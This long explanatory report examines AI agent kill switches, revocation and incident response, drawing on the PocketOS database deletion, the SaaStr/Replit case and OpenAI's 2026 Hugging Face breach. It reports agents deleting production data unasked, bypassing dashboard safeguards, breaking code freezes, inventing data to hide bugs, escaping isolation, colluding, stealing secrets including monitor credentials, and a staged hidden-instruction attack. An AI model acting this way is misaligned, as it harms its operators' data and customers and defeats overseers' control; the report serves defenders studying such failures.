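*Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article about a ServiceNow product, recounts the PocketOS deletion, which ServiceNow's chief executive used to promote the product. The article calls the victim "Rabbit OS", but the details match PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It describes the backups as gone, although PocketOS had recovered its data more than a week earlier. It also says the agent "gained elevated permissions", but PocketOS had stored a key with those permissions where the agent could find it.

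An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given by Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume containing the production database.

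Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He says Railway offers no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says customers could limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane's token gave access to everything in the account.

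Cursor and PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane concludes that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits, which is similar to IMDA's advice.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, and the most recent other copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

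On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site backups in case of disaster, and that the delete command had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Before the recovery, PocketOS's customers had to work for up to three days without the most recent three months of data.

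Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, but he blames Railway more, for carrying out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface treated the request like any other with a valid token, but he accepts that the design needed to change. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

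Crane says much less about PocketOS's role. The company had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Under IMDA's principle that deployers remain accountable, PocketOS had to answer to its customers, the rental firms, whatever its suppliers had done.

### The argument from speed

If a person watching the agent at PocketOS had needed one minute to notice the problem and halt it, the deletion would already have been over for 51 seconds. Even a much faster reaction would not have helped once Railway had accepted the command, as with the bank in the invoice example. The last chance to intervene was while the agent was searching for a token, and an observer would have had to understand within moments why that search was dangerous.

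NHI Mgmt Group, an industry organisation that studies and teaches machine identity security, argues that human access reviews depend on having time to notice a problem and withdraw permissions before the next risky action, and that agents may act too quickly for that. The group also warns that stopping an agent can itself cause harm, a risk that the EU's trading rules also address. It recommends checking every sensitive request against current policy and reducing an agent's access in stages.

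If the argument is right, the authority to stop an agent is useless against a single fast act, such as the PocketOS deletion, unless something else slows the act down. Reducing access in stages would not have helped either, because lowering an agent's permissions takes a person as long as withdrawing them all. An automatic check could have blocked the deletion, but only if it covered the route the agent took. Railway had safeguards in its dashboard, but the agent bypassed them by sending its command directly to an older interface.

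The warning that stopping an agent can itself cause harm matters little here. If someone halts a coding agent during a test task, a developer has to wait or finish the work by hand.

### The decisions that came earlier

People at the companies involved could have prevented or limited the loss with decisions made long before either deletion. The table matches each decision to the role that would normally make it in a larger organisation.

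| Decision | Who takes it | Likely effect at SaaStr | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for production | Security team, using options the hosting company offers | The agent could have deleted only test data | Railway would have refused a token limited to staging |
| Delayed deletion | Hosting company | Lemkin could have cancelled, if the delay covered tables as well as whole databases | Crane could have cancelled within 48 hours |
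| Independent backups | Engineering team makes them; internal audit checks that they can be restored | Lemkin could have ignored the agent's claim that the data was lost | PocketOS would have lost hours or days of bookings, not three months |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Agent owner chooses the actions; suppliers enforce the wait | Lemkin could have rejected the command | Crane could have rejected the deletion |

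Separate credentials are the strongest of these measures because they work even if nobody is watching. The separation has to apply to every credential the agent can reach. PocketOS had given its agent a task in staging, but the stray token also gave access to production. A security team that listed only the credentials it had deliberately issued to the agent would have missed that token.

Backups matter most when every other measure has failed, but a company can check them before then. If someone at PocketOS had tried in early April to restore the database from a copy outside Railway, they would have found that the copy was months out of date.

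Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that requirement, because an agent can type the name too. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, is better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox.

Neither founder's account mentions a security team, a compliance officer or an internal auditor. In a small business, one person may do all of these jobs and be too busy to ever review the hosting company's default settings, so those defaults are especially important. In a larger company, a compliance officer could not have stopped a nine-second deletion, but could have refused to let an agent work near customer records until someone had shown that the backups could be restored.

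### When a stop still limits the loss

Some destructive acts last long enough for a person to interrupt them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) describe the same alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, about 466 a second, stopping it after one minute would have saved about 20,000 files, and stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000. At Knight Capital, where the faulty router ran for 45 minutes, stopping it after one minute would have avoided nearly all of the loss.

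Other failures involve separate acts over a longer period. The SaaStr deletion may have taken seconds, but SaaStr says the agent repeatedly changed code during freezes, and Slashdot's summary adds that it invented data to cover up bugs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin saw it break a freeze again within seconds of his complaining about an earlier violation. It is unclear how many of these violations came before the deletion. Any violation that came before it was a reason to disconnect the agent from the database, and Lemkin would have had time to do so, but Replit did not give him a control that worked.

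Stopping an agent can also prevent further damage after it has done something harmful quickly. Abdelwahab says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no data for this, and he works for the company whose interface carried out the deletion, so it may suit him to emphasise the agent's failings. But further damage was possible at PocketOS, because the token still gave access to everything else in the account. Halting the agent and revoking the token in the first few minutes would have protected whatever was left.

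Delayed deletion gives people far more time to use their authority. Before the incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. Abdelwahab explains in an engineering post that the system calculates a future deletion time and marks the volume for deletion. Crane had raised the alarm within ten minutes, which was too late to stop a nine-second deletion but well within a 48-hour delay.

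A 48-hour delay helps only if someone who is allowed to cancel the deletion sees it in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company whose only authorised employee was away for the weekend would have found the volume gone on Monday.

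## How kill-switch products revoke an agent's access

Crane could have protected the rest of PocketOS's account by revoking a single token. A large company may have hundreds of agents with several credentials each, and few people there could remember which key belongs to which agent. Software suppliers now sell "kill switch" products to find and revoke an agent's credentials. Stopping an agent completely takes six steps, and the products documented so far perform only some of them.

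### The six steps of a stop

Staff first have to identify the agent and any sub-agents it has started. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, asks customers to register every agent under a unique name and ID. According to *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's documentation for its Agent Kill Switch, an agent's requests carry a token that names both the agent and the person it is acting for. The switch checks the agent's identifier for an exact match on a block list. Blocking a parent agent's identifier therefore doesn't block a sub-agent that has its own.

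The next step is to end the agent's program, which requires control over the machine where it runs. That may be an employee's laptop, a company server or a cloud platform, and a tool that can end programs on one may not work on the others.

Staff then have to keep the agent from starting again. CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on its customers' computers, says its AI Kill Switch prevents an agent from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines. If a scheduler can start the agent on a machine outside that group, the agent will restart there.

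Revoking credentials takes more than one action. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, tells administrators in a support article to disable three things separately: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but those it already holds stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

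Cutting network access can also take several steps. An agent usually has separate routes to its model, the company's systems and the internet, and staff may have to close each in a different place.

Preserving the logs has to start early, because ending a program can erase its working memory. MuleSoft claims that every use of its switch writes a "hash-chained" record of who intervened, when, at what scope and what the stop affected. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the fingerprints that follow. This exposes tampering, but it can't show whether an entry was accurate in the first place. MuleSoft's record also describes the stop, but an incident lead mostly needs to know what the agent did in the hour before it.

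### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft's switch works at a gateway, a checkpoint that traffic between agents and models has to pass through. When someone quarantines an agent, the gateway blocks its requests to the model, so the agent can't choose its next step, though its program may still be running.

In its launch post, MuleSoft says customers can stop a single request, a session, one agent or an entire tenant (everything in a customer's account). In an earlier post, it promised they could stop one session, one type of agent or the whole fleet. The documentation covers only quarantining individual agents. A buyer who needs to stop one conversation without interrupting the agent's other work should ask for a demonstration first.

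The launch post also claims that no gateway route will carry a quarantined agent's traffic. But according to MuleSoft's documentation, the block applies only to routes where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy. If a company has ten routes to its models and installs the policy on nine, a quarantined agent can still use the tenth. The documentation also says the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

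A separate detection policy flags suspicious behaviour, but a person must review the flags and either quarantine the agent or clear the flags. MuleSoft lists one set of permissions for the whole feature, including permission to create and edit gateway instances. To let a compliance officer quarantine agents, a company would apparently have to grant those technical permissions too, or have an engineer act on the officer's instructions. The same set covers restoring an agent, so a company that wants different people to stop and restart agents has to arrange that separation itself.

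MuleSoft says a single "Restore" returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, without anyone having to repair data manually. That can be true of the agent's own memory, but the gateway can't reverse changes the agent made to a ledger or a customer record. If a hidden instruction in an email misled the agent, restoring its exact state may also restore the instruction.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

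CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike says the switch can terminate an agent, block its relaunch and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers these actions, and the system logs each one. The company describes the switch as "available today", but says termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer where the agent runs).

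EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that customers received only one working control that day, which cuts an agent's access to its model through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's or another supplier's. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers, and gave no date for termination on the endpoint. In the summary of its blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) likewise promises "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for wider containment. Several news outlets, however, reported all three actions as immediately available.

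In a second release on the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) criticizes competitors' tools that work only on the network. It says they can't stop an agent's actions, since the agent runs on the endpoint, and that they "go blind" when an agent uses a model stored on the same machine. Both points apply to a kill switch that works only at the gateway. A coding agent with a local model would never send a request that the gateway could block.

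The same release describes controls over what agents may access as planned features, so a security team that uses the kill switch still has to revoke the agent's credentials somewhere else. CrowdStrike has since announced that it will extend the switch to OpenShell, NVIDIA's controlled environment for running agents. CrowdStrike (2026) says defenders will be able to terminate agents inside that environment, though parts of that work are also still planned.

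George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. ServiceNow had demonstrated an off switch on stage six months earlier.

### ServiceNow's AI Control Tower

ServiceNow sells software for managing company workflows, and its AI Control Tower keeps an inventory of a customer's AI systems. In ServiceNow's demonstration, described by Fortune (2026), a simulated alert flagged an instruction that someone had hidden in an agent. The instruction told the agent to ignore pricing rules, charge $1 for shipping and leave the change out of the log. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had touched and opened a high-priority security incident. This covers more of the six steps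 than MuleSoft's documented quarantine does, but ServiceNow staged both the attack and the response.

TechTarget reported that, at an earlier press briefing, ServiceNow showed a version that could run by itself or wait for human approval. The customer therefore decides whether a person has to approve the stop. TechTarget also reported that the features would ship in August.

The product has since appeared in ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), which the company has kept updating. The switch can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow's own agents and those on two Amazon services, with "limited support" for Google's Vertex AI. It revokes agents' session tokens through Okta. ServiceNow can also find agents on Microsoft's platforms and add them to the inventory, but the notes do not list those platforms among the ones where the switch works. A manager could easily assume that the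 switch works on every agent in the inventory.

ServiceNow uses the name "kill switch" for a quite different feature. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a circuit breaker for triggers, the events that start an agent, when a faulty setting makes them fire too often. A job checks the records once a day, so a trigger that fired every second could start an agent 86,400 times between checks. By default the job only sends warning emails, and even in its strictest mode it disables a trigger only after sustained breaches.

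### The NCSC's emergency controls

None of these products clearly meets the standard in the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026. According to Turner's summary, the guidance calls for controls that restrict an agent's network access as well as break its link to the model.

MuleSoft and CrowdStrike block an agent at the model gateway, which cuts it off from the model if its requests pass through that gateway. This doesn't restrict the agent's other connections. Suppose an agent has written and started a script that copies customer records to an outside server. The script doesn't need the model to run, so it will keep copying after the gateway has blocked the agent. To stop it, someone has to block the route to the outside server or withdraw the script's access to the records.

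A company can do much of what a kill-switch product does without buying one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each one an identity on the cloud platform where it runs. Staff can then use the platform's existing controls to limit or revoke that identity's access. This takes more preparation than installing a product, but a company that buys one still has to list its agents.

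### How long a revoked token keeps working

An access token is a pass that an agent presents with each request. Many tokens contain their own expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, so the receiving system can verify them without contacting the issuer. This saves time on every request, but the system may still accept a token after someone has revoked it.

If the receiving system doesn't recheck tokens, an agent can keep using a revoked token until it expires. The number of calls it can still make is its calls per second multiplied by the seconds left on the token. An agent that makes one call a second on a 60-minute token can make up to 3,600 calls if staff revoke the token just after the agent receives it. If they revoke it at a random moment, 30 minutes remain on average, which allows 1,800 calls.

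Some products are designed to leave an agent's existing tokens valid after its access is revoked. According to *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for software company GDP Labs' agent gateway, a permanently revoked agent's tokens remain valid until they expire, as a suspended agent's do. Okta's marketing offers to shut down a rogue agent "the moment you need to", but according to its support article, an administrator has to start the process by hand and also explicitly revoke existing tokens.

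Companies can shorten the delay by issuing tokens that expire sooner, or by having the receiving system check a token's status with the issuer more often. The table shows both methods for an agent that makes one call a second around the clock. The last column is the total number of token renewals and status checks.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Most calls after revocation | Requests to the issuer per day |
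|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no recheck | 60 minutes | 3,600 | 24 |
| 15-minute token, no recheck | 15 minutes | 900 | 96 |
| 5-minute token, no recheck | 5 minutes | 300 | 288 |
| 1-minute token, no recheck | 1 minute | 60 | 1,440 |
| 60-minute token, recheck every 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 | 8,664 |
| 60-minute token, check on every call | Almost none | Only calls already accepted | 86,424 |

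Shortening a token's lifetime from 60 minutes to five removes over 90% of the exposure and adds only 264 requests a day. Checking every call adds far more requests and makes each receiving system depend on the issuer. If the issuer fails, the system has to either refuse all agents, including healthy ones, or accept tokens it can't check. A company might reasonably check every payment and deletion but use five-minute tokens for reading documents.

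These figures assume one agent that can't renew its token. Ten overlooked sub-agents with their own 60-minute tokens could make 36,000 calls in the same hour. If staff revoke the current token but the agent can still request another, the number of calls has no upper limit, which is why Okta's three components matter.

A block at the gateway avoids the delay for calls that pass through it, because the gateway can check each request against the block list regardless of how long the token has left. Calls that go straight to a database or a payment service bypass the model gateway, so they can continue until the token expires. None of these measures would have helped PocketOS, where a single call caused the nine-second deletion.

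### Restricting an agent by degrees

Staff may hesitate to shut down an agent that is doing useful work when the evidence against it is weak, and the agent keeps all its powers in the meantime. A smaller restriction is easier to order on suspicion alone. With an invoice agent, a clerk might first lower the maximum payment, then require approval for every payment, then remove the payment tool but still let the agent read invoices, and finally shut it down.

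Existing products support several of these intermediate steps. In Okta's example, a procurement agent can approve invoices up to $10,000, and the system checks the limit at each request. In another of its posts, MuleSoft distinguishes a hard stop from a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the security firm Straiker lets customers suspend an agent, withdraw its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline.

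Rate limits also reduce the harm from long-lived tokens. If the receiving system accepts only ten calls a minute from a suspect agent, the 60-minute token in the table allows 600 further calls instead of 3,600. The system can apply the limit before anyone determines whether the agent has done anything wrong.

But a partial restriction leaves the agent running, and an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it. In CrowdStrike's release, its president, Michael Sentonas, says the company sees this "every week", though CrowdStrike sells the remedy and gives no figures. The PocketOS agent did behave this way when it encountered a credential mismatch. Removing one tool from an agent that can still find other credentials could make its behaviour less predictable. A soft stop is also a poor choice when the work in progress is the problem, such as a batch of payments to a false account.

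Staff should choose between a partial and a full stop based on the suspected cause of the problem. If an agent is making ordinary mistakes, such as misreading invoice totals, staff can see what it gets wrong and restrict only that. If they suspect that an attacker is directing the agent, or find it using access that nobody gave it, they should cut it off completely because they can't know what it will try next.

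Few companies appear ready to stop an agent automatically. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, while 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% just log it.

### Knowing when to press the button

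Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the attention to kill switches may be misplaced. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes him as saying that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

PYMNTS points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a real login, so security tools register an authorised user doing an authorised task. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a WanAware survey of IT leaders in which about 90% were confident of finding a rogue agent, but just 26% believed they could gauge its effects within minutes. The respondents were rating their own abilities, and WanAware sells monitoring, so the real figures may be lower.

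Settings can weaken detection further. In MuleSoft's detection policy, a customer who adds no rules gets no alerts. By default, the policy also waits an hour before sending a second alert about the same agent and the same kind of problem, so a team that overlooks the first, as Knight's staff overlooked their 97 emails, may not be alerted again until then. Customers can reduce the wait to a minute.

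Whether detection is the harder problem depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose an agent makes one harmful call a second, staff need 20 minutes to notice and five to decide, and the agent's token keeps working for 60 minutes after they revoke access. The agent makes 1,200 calls before anyone notices, 300 during the decision and 3,600 after revocation, for a total of 5,100. Most of the harm therefore comes from slow revocation. With a five-minute token, the total falls to 1,800, and two-thirds of those calls come before anyone notices. Halving the detection time would then save 600 calls, while instant revocation would save only 300. Parnes's objection applies best to companies that already use short-lived tokens.

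MuleSoft argues instead that staff need less evidence to stop an agent when the stop is cheap and reversible. The argument depends on the figures. If letting a real failure continue costs €5,000 more than stopping it, and a mistaken stop costs €50, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure exceeds about 1%. If the only available stop takes down a dozen healthy agents and a mistake costs €5,000, the threshold rises to 50%. MuleSoft says a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime, but that assumes someone investigates within seconds and the agent had left nothing half finished.

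Some problems can also be detected without judging the agent's intentions. In IT Brew's article on kill switches, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests routing agents' calls through a gateway that checks for sudden rises in the call rate and unusually large requests for data. An automatic trigger can act on such signals. According to TechRadar, one from Trust3 AI disables an agent when its security score falls below a preset level. Such triggers would probably catch an agent stuck in a loop, but would be less likely to catch one that sends a single confidential file to the wrong person. Parnes is right that a faster stop adds little for that kind of error.

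### When the provider withdraws the model

A model provider can also stop a company's agents. It may suspend the company's account, perhaps over a suspected breach of its terms, or withdraw a model from all customers because it has found a fault. The company does not control the timing, and its agents stop even if they were working properly.

When a provider withdraws a model, the immediate effect on the deployer resembles that of a block at the model gateway. The deployer's agents can't choose their next steps, but their credentials remain valid and any scripts they have started keep running. In the invoice example, if the provider had withdrawn the model at 10:00, the bank would still have sent the queued payments at noon unless the manufacturer's staff had called the bank.

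Some companies keep a second model ready so that agents can resume quickly. But the replacement may interpret the same instructions differently, and it inherits the same tools and permissions. If the system switches models automatically, a change that would normally require testing happens during an incident. A safer arrangement would let the replacement only read data and draft actions until the agent owner approves it for payments or deletions.

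IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should operate the kill switch when AI is built into business software. Both need one, because the vendor can act on a fault that affects every customer, and the customer can see what its own agents are doing to its records. The customer should at least ask the vendor for notice before a planned withdrawal of the AI and a contact who answers during an unplanned one. Banks write these terms into their contracts, along with fallback plans.

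### Proposed US laws on shutting down AI

In July 2026 US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt those systems. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" to make it easier to shut AI systems down.

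Both bills were still proposals when IT Brew described them in the autumn, and neither binds anyone unless it becomes law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

As IT Brew describes it, the House bill places its duty on developers. A manufacturer that uses a purchased model to pay invoices would not have to build anything, but it would depend on a supplier with a tested way to halt the model, and a halt could affect every agent the manufacturer runs on it. A duty to be able to stop a model is different from a duty to stop it in particular circumstances. The circumstances matter more to a deployer, because it can plan for a halt if it knows what would cause one and how much warning it would get.

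Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch would be "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. People already run copies of some models on their own machines, where the developer can't shut them off. Rebholz wants companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out.

His objection is strong against a switch for all AI but weaker against the House bill as IT Brew describes it, since a developer can halt a model that runs only on machines it controls. Disruption is the more serious problem for those models. If hospitals, banks and utilities all use the same model, halting it to prevent one disaster might cause several smaller ones, and the developer may not know which customers would suffer most.

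In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the creation of an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express reports that the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option. The panel will study how such a switch could work, but California companies have no new duty to install one until the state adopts a rule.

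## How OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 were contained and reported

Before the House bill, agents that OpenAI was running on its own research systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed these agents and was testing several of them, so it was both provider and deployer and controlled the machines they ran on. A manufacturer that buys an invoice agent controls much less. The case is still useful because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers published dates, and often times, for what staff noticed and stopped.

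For these tests, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure how well the agents attacked computer systems. The agents got around the limits meant to isolate them, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their test.

### Three warnings before the attack

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service for installing software, and the next day responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control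 of it.

OpenAI reacted quickly to the third warning. On 5 July it took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

The repair had closed the route to administrator control, but agents could still find ways to pass messages between tests. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen such messages. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in July still did not know how significant the messages were. Whoever approved the restart probably underestimated the problem. OpenAI does not say who that was or what they had to check first.

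Its account of 27 June has a similar gap. The on-call staff may have had the authority to stop the test and chosen not to use it, or they may have advised someone else who had it. They had a plausible reason to let the test run, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software and alarming activity is normal there. But this activity had spread beyond the software the agents were supposed to attack. If OpenAI's rules had required stopping the test after any activity outside the test area, the staff would not have had to judge how dangerous the activity was.

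OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ slightly on the early warning signs. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

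### How each company noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an alert system that uses AI to sort security signals flagged the break-in. The company later published a technical timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). It shows that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. The security team eventually cut network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

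Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI did not initially know that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders following up on that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

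In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems six days earlier. OpenAI connected the activity to that attack only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI stopped, and how long it took

The table lists each stop with the person or group that the companies credit with it.

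| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Who acted, according to the companies | What happened about a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | On-call staff advised that a stop was unnecessary | The test continued |
| 5 July | The shared software service and the agents' credentials | OpenAI, after its incident responders investigated | Tests resumed on 7 July; OpenAI names no approver |
| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | None |
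| 19–20 July | ExploitGym tests already running, then all new ones | OpenAI's incident responders began the stop | ExploitGym was still disabled later in July |
| 23–29 July | The main research model and related models | OpenAI; no person or team named | Case by case, with new restrictions and reviews |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI; no person or team named | Some research work was slowly resuming by 26 August |

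OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. In July, responders were cutting off agents already doing harm, whereas the August pauses delayed the training of other models until OpenAI had tested its safeguards.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin halting the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents obtained 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so a longer delay might also have left OpenAI unable to see what was happening.

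OpenAI then had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model. The next day it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the research systems, its list of what to stop was still incomplete nine days after it had linked its agents to the attack. The search would probably be harder for a company whose agents run on several suppliers' platforms.

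### Who had authority to order a stop

OpenAI does not name an individual who ordered any of these stops. It describes a company-wide response, with regular reports to executives. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI does not say that either body ordered a stop or approved a restart.

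OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but its promised reforms suggest that it was unclear who had the authority to act. It now intends to settle who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration when a model acts against its developers' intentions. It is also building a tool that can halt tests across the company by agent, workload or type of test, and another that ends a test if nobody answers an alert.

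For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since a responder who is still unsure after half an hour has to stop the agent. If the rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had reached a responder immediately, the responder would have paused the agents by 12:33, about two hours before they read the 956 secrets.

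The rule might not have helped on 27 June. Its 30-minute limit covers only the most severe alerts, so it depends on a person or program rating each alert correctly. Responders could not have dismissed that day's alert as false, because the activity was real, but they evidently did not think it was serious.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This monitoring reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI was not using it on these tests. The claim is plausible, but the comparison favours the new system because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitor. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

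### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident while its own investigation was continuing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

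METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals METR pointed out. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editorial decisions, but it stood by its findings.

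METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR therefore can't confirm who declined to stop the test on 27 June or why someone thought it was safe to restart on 7 July. CrowdStrike, which released its kill switch that November, helped OpenAI check its main findings, but did so as an adviser to OpenAI's outside lawyers.

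METR wants wider investigations in future, in which independent researchers establish why an agent misbehaved and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder. These could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to give the public basic facts. Neither kind would necessarily cover who had the authority to stop the agent, but a deploying company could ask its internal auditors to look into that.

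### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's other incident that summer involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent accessed the portal on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October.

The 84 days between the access and the notice include two delays. Depending on the day of discovery, the access went undetected for 44 to 74 days, and the notice followed 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. The second depends on how long a company takes to establish the facts and on who is allowed to send the notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could help confirm it.

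A late notice also makes it harder for the recipient to investigate, because organisations often delete logs after a set period. Australia's Privacy Act generally gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected serious data breach, starting when the organisation itself suspects one. An agency that first hears of a possible breach after 84 days therefore starts its assessment only then.

### Seven steps and four roles

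A response to an agent incident has seven steps, some of which overlap. For example, the company may have to notify a regulator before it has finished containing the problem.

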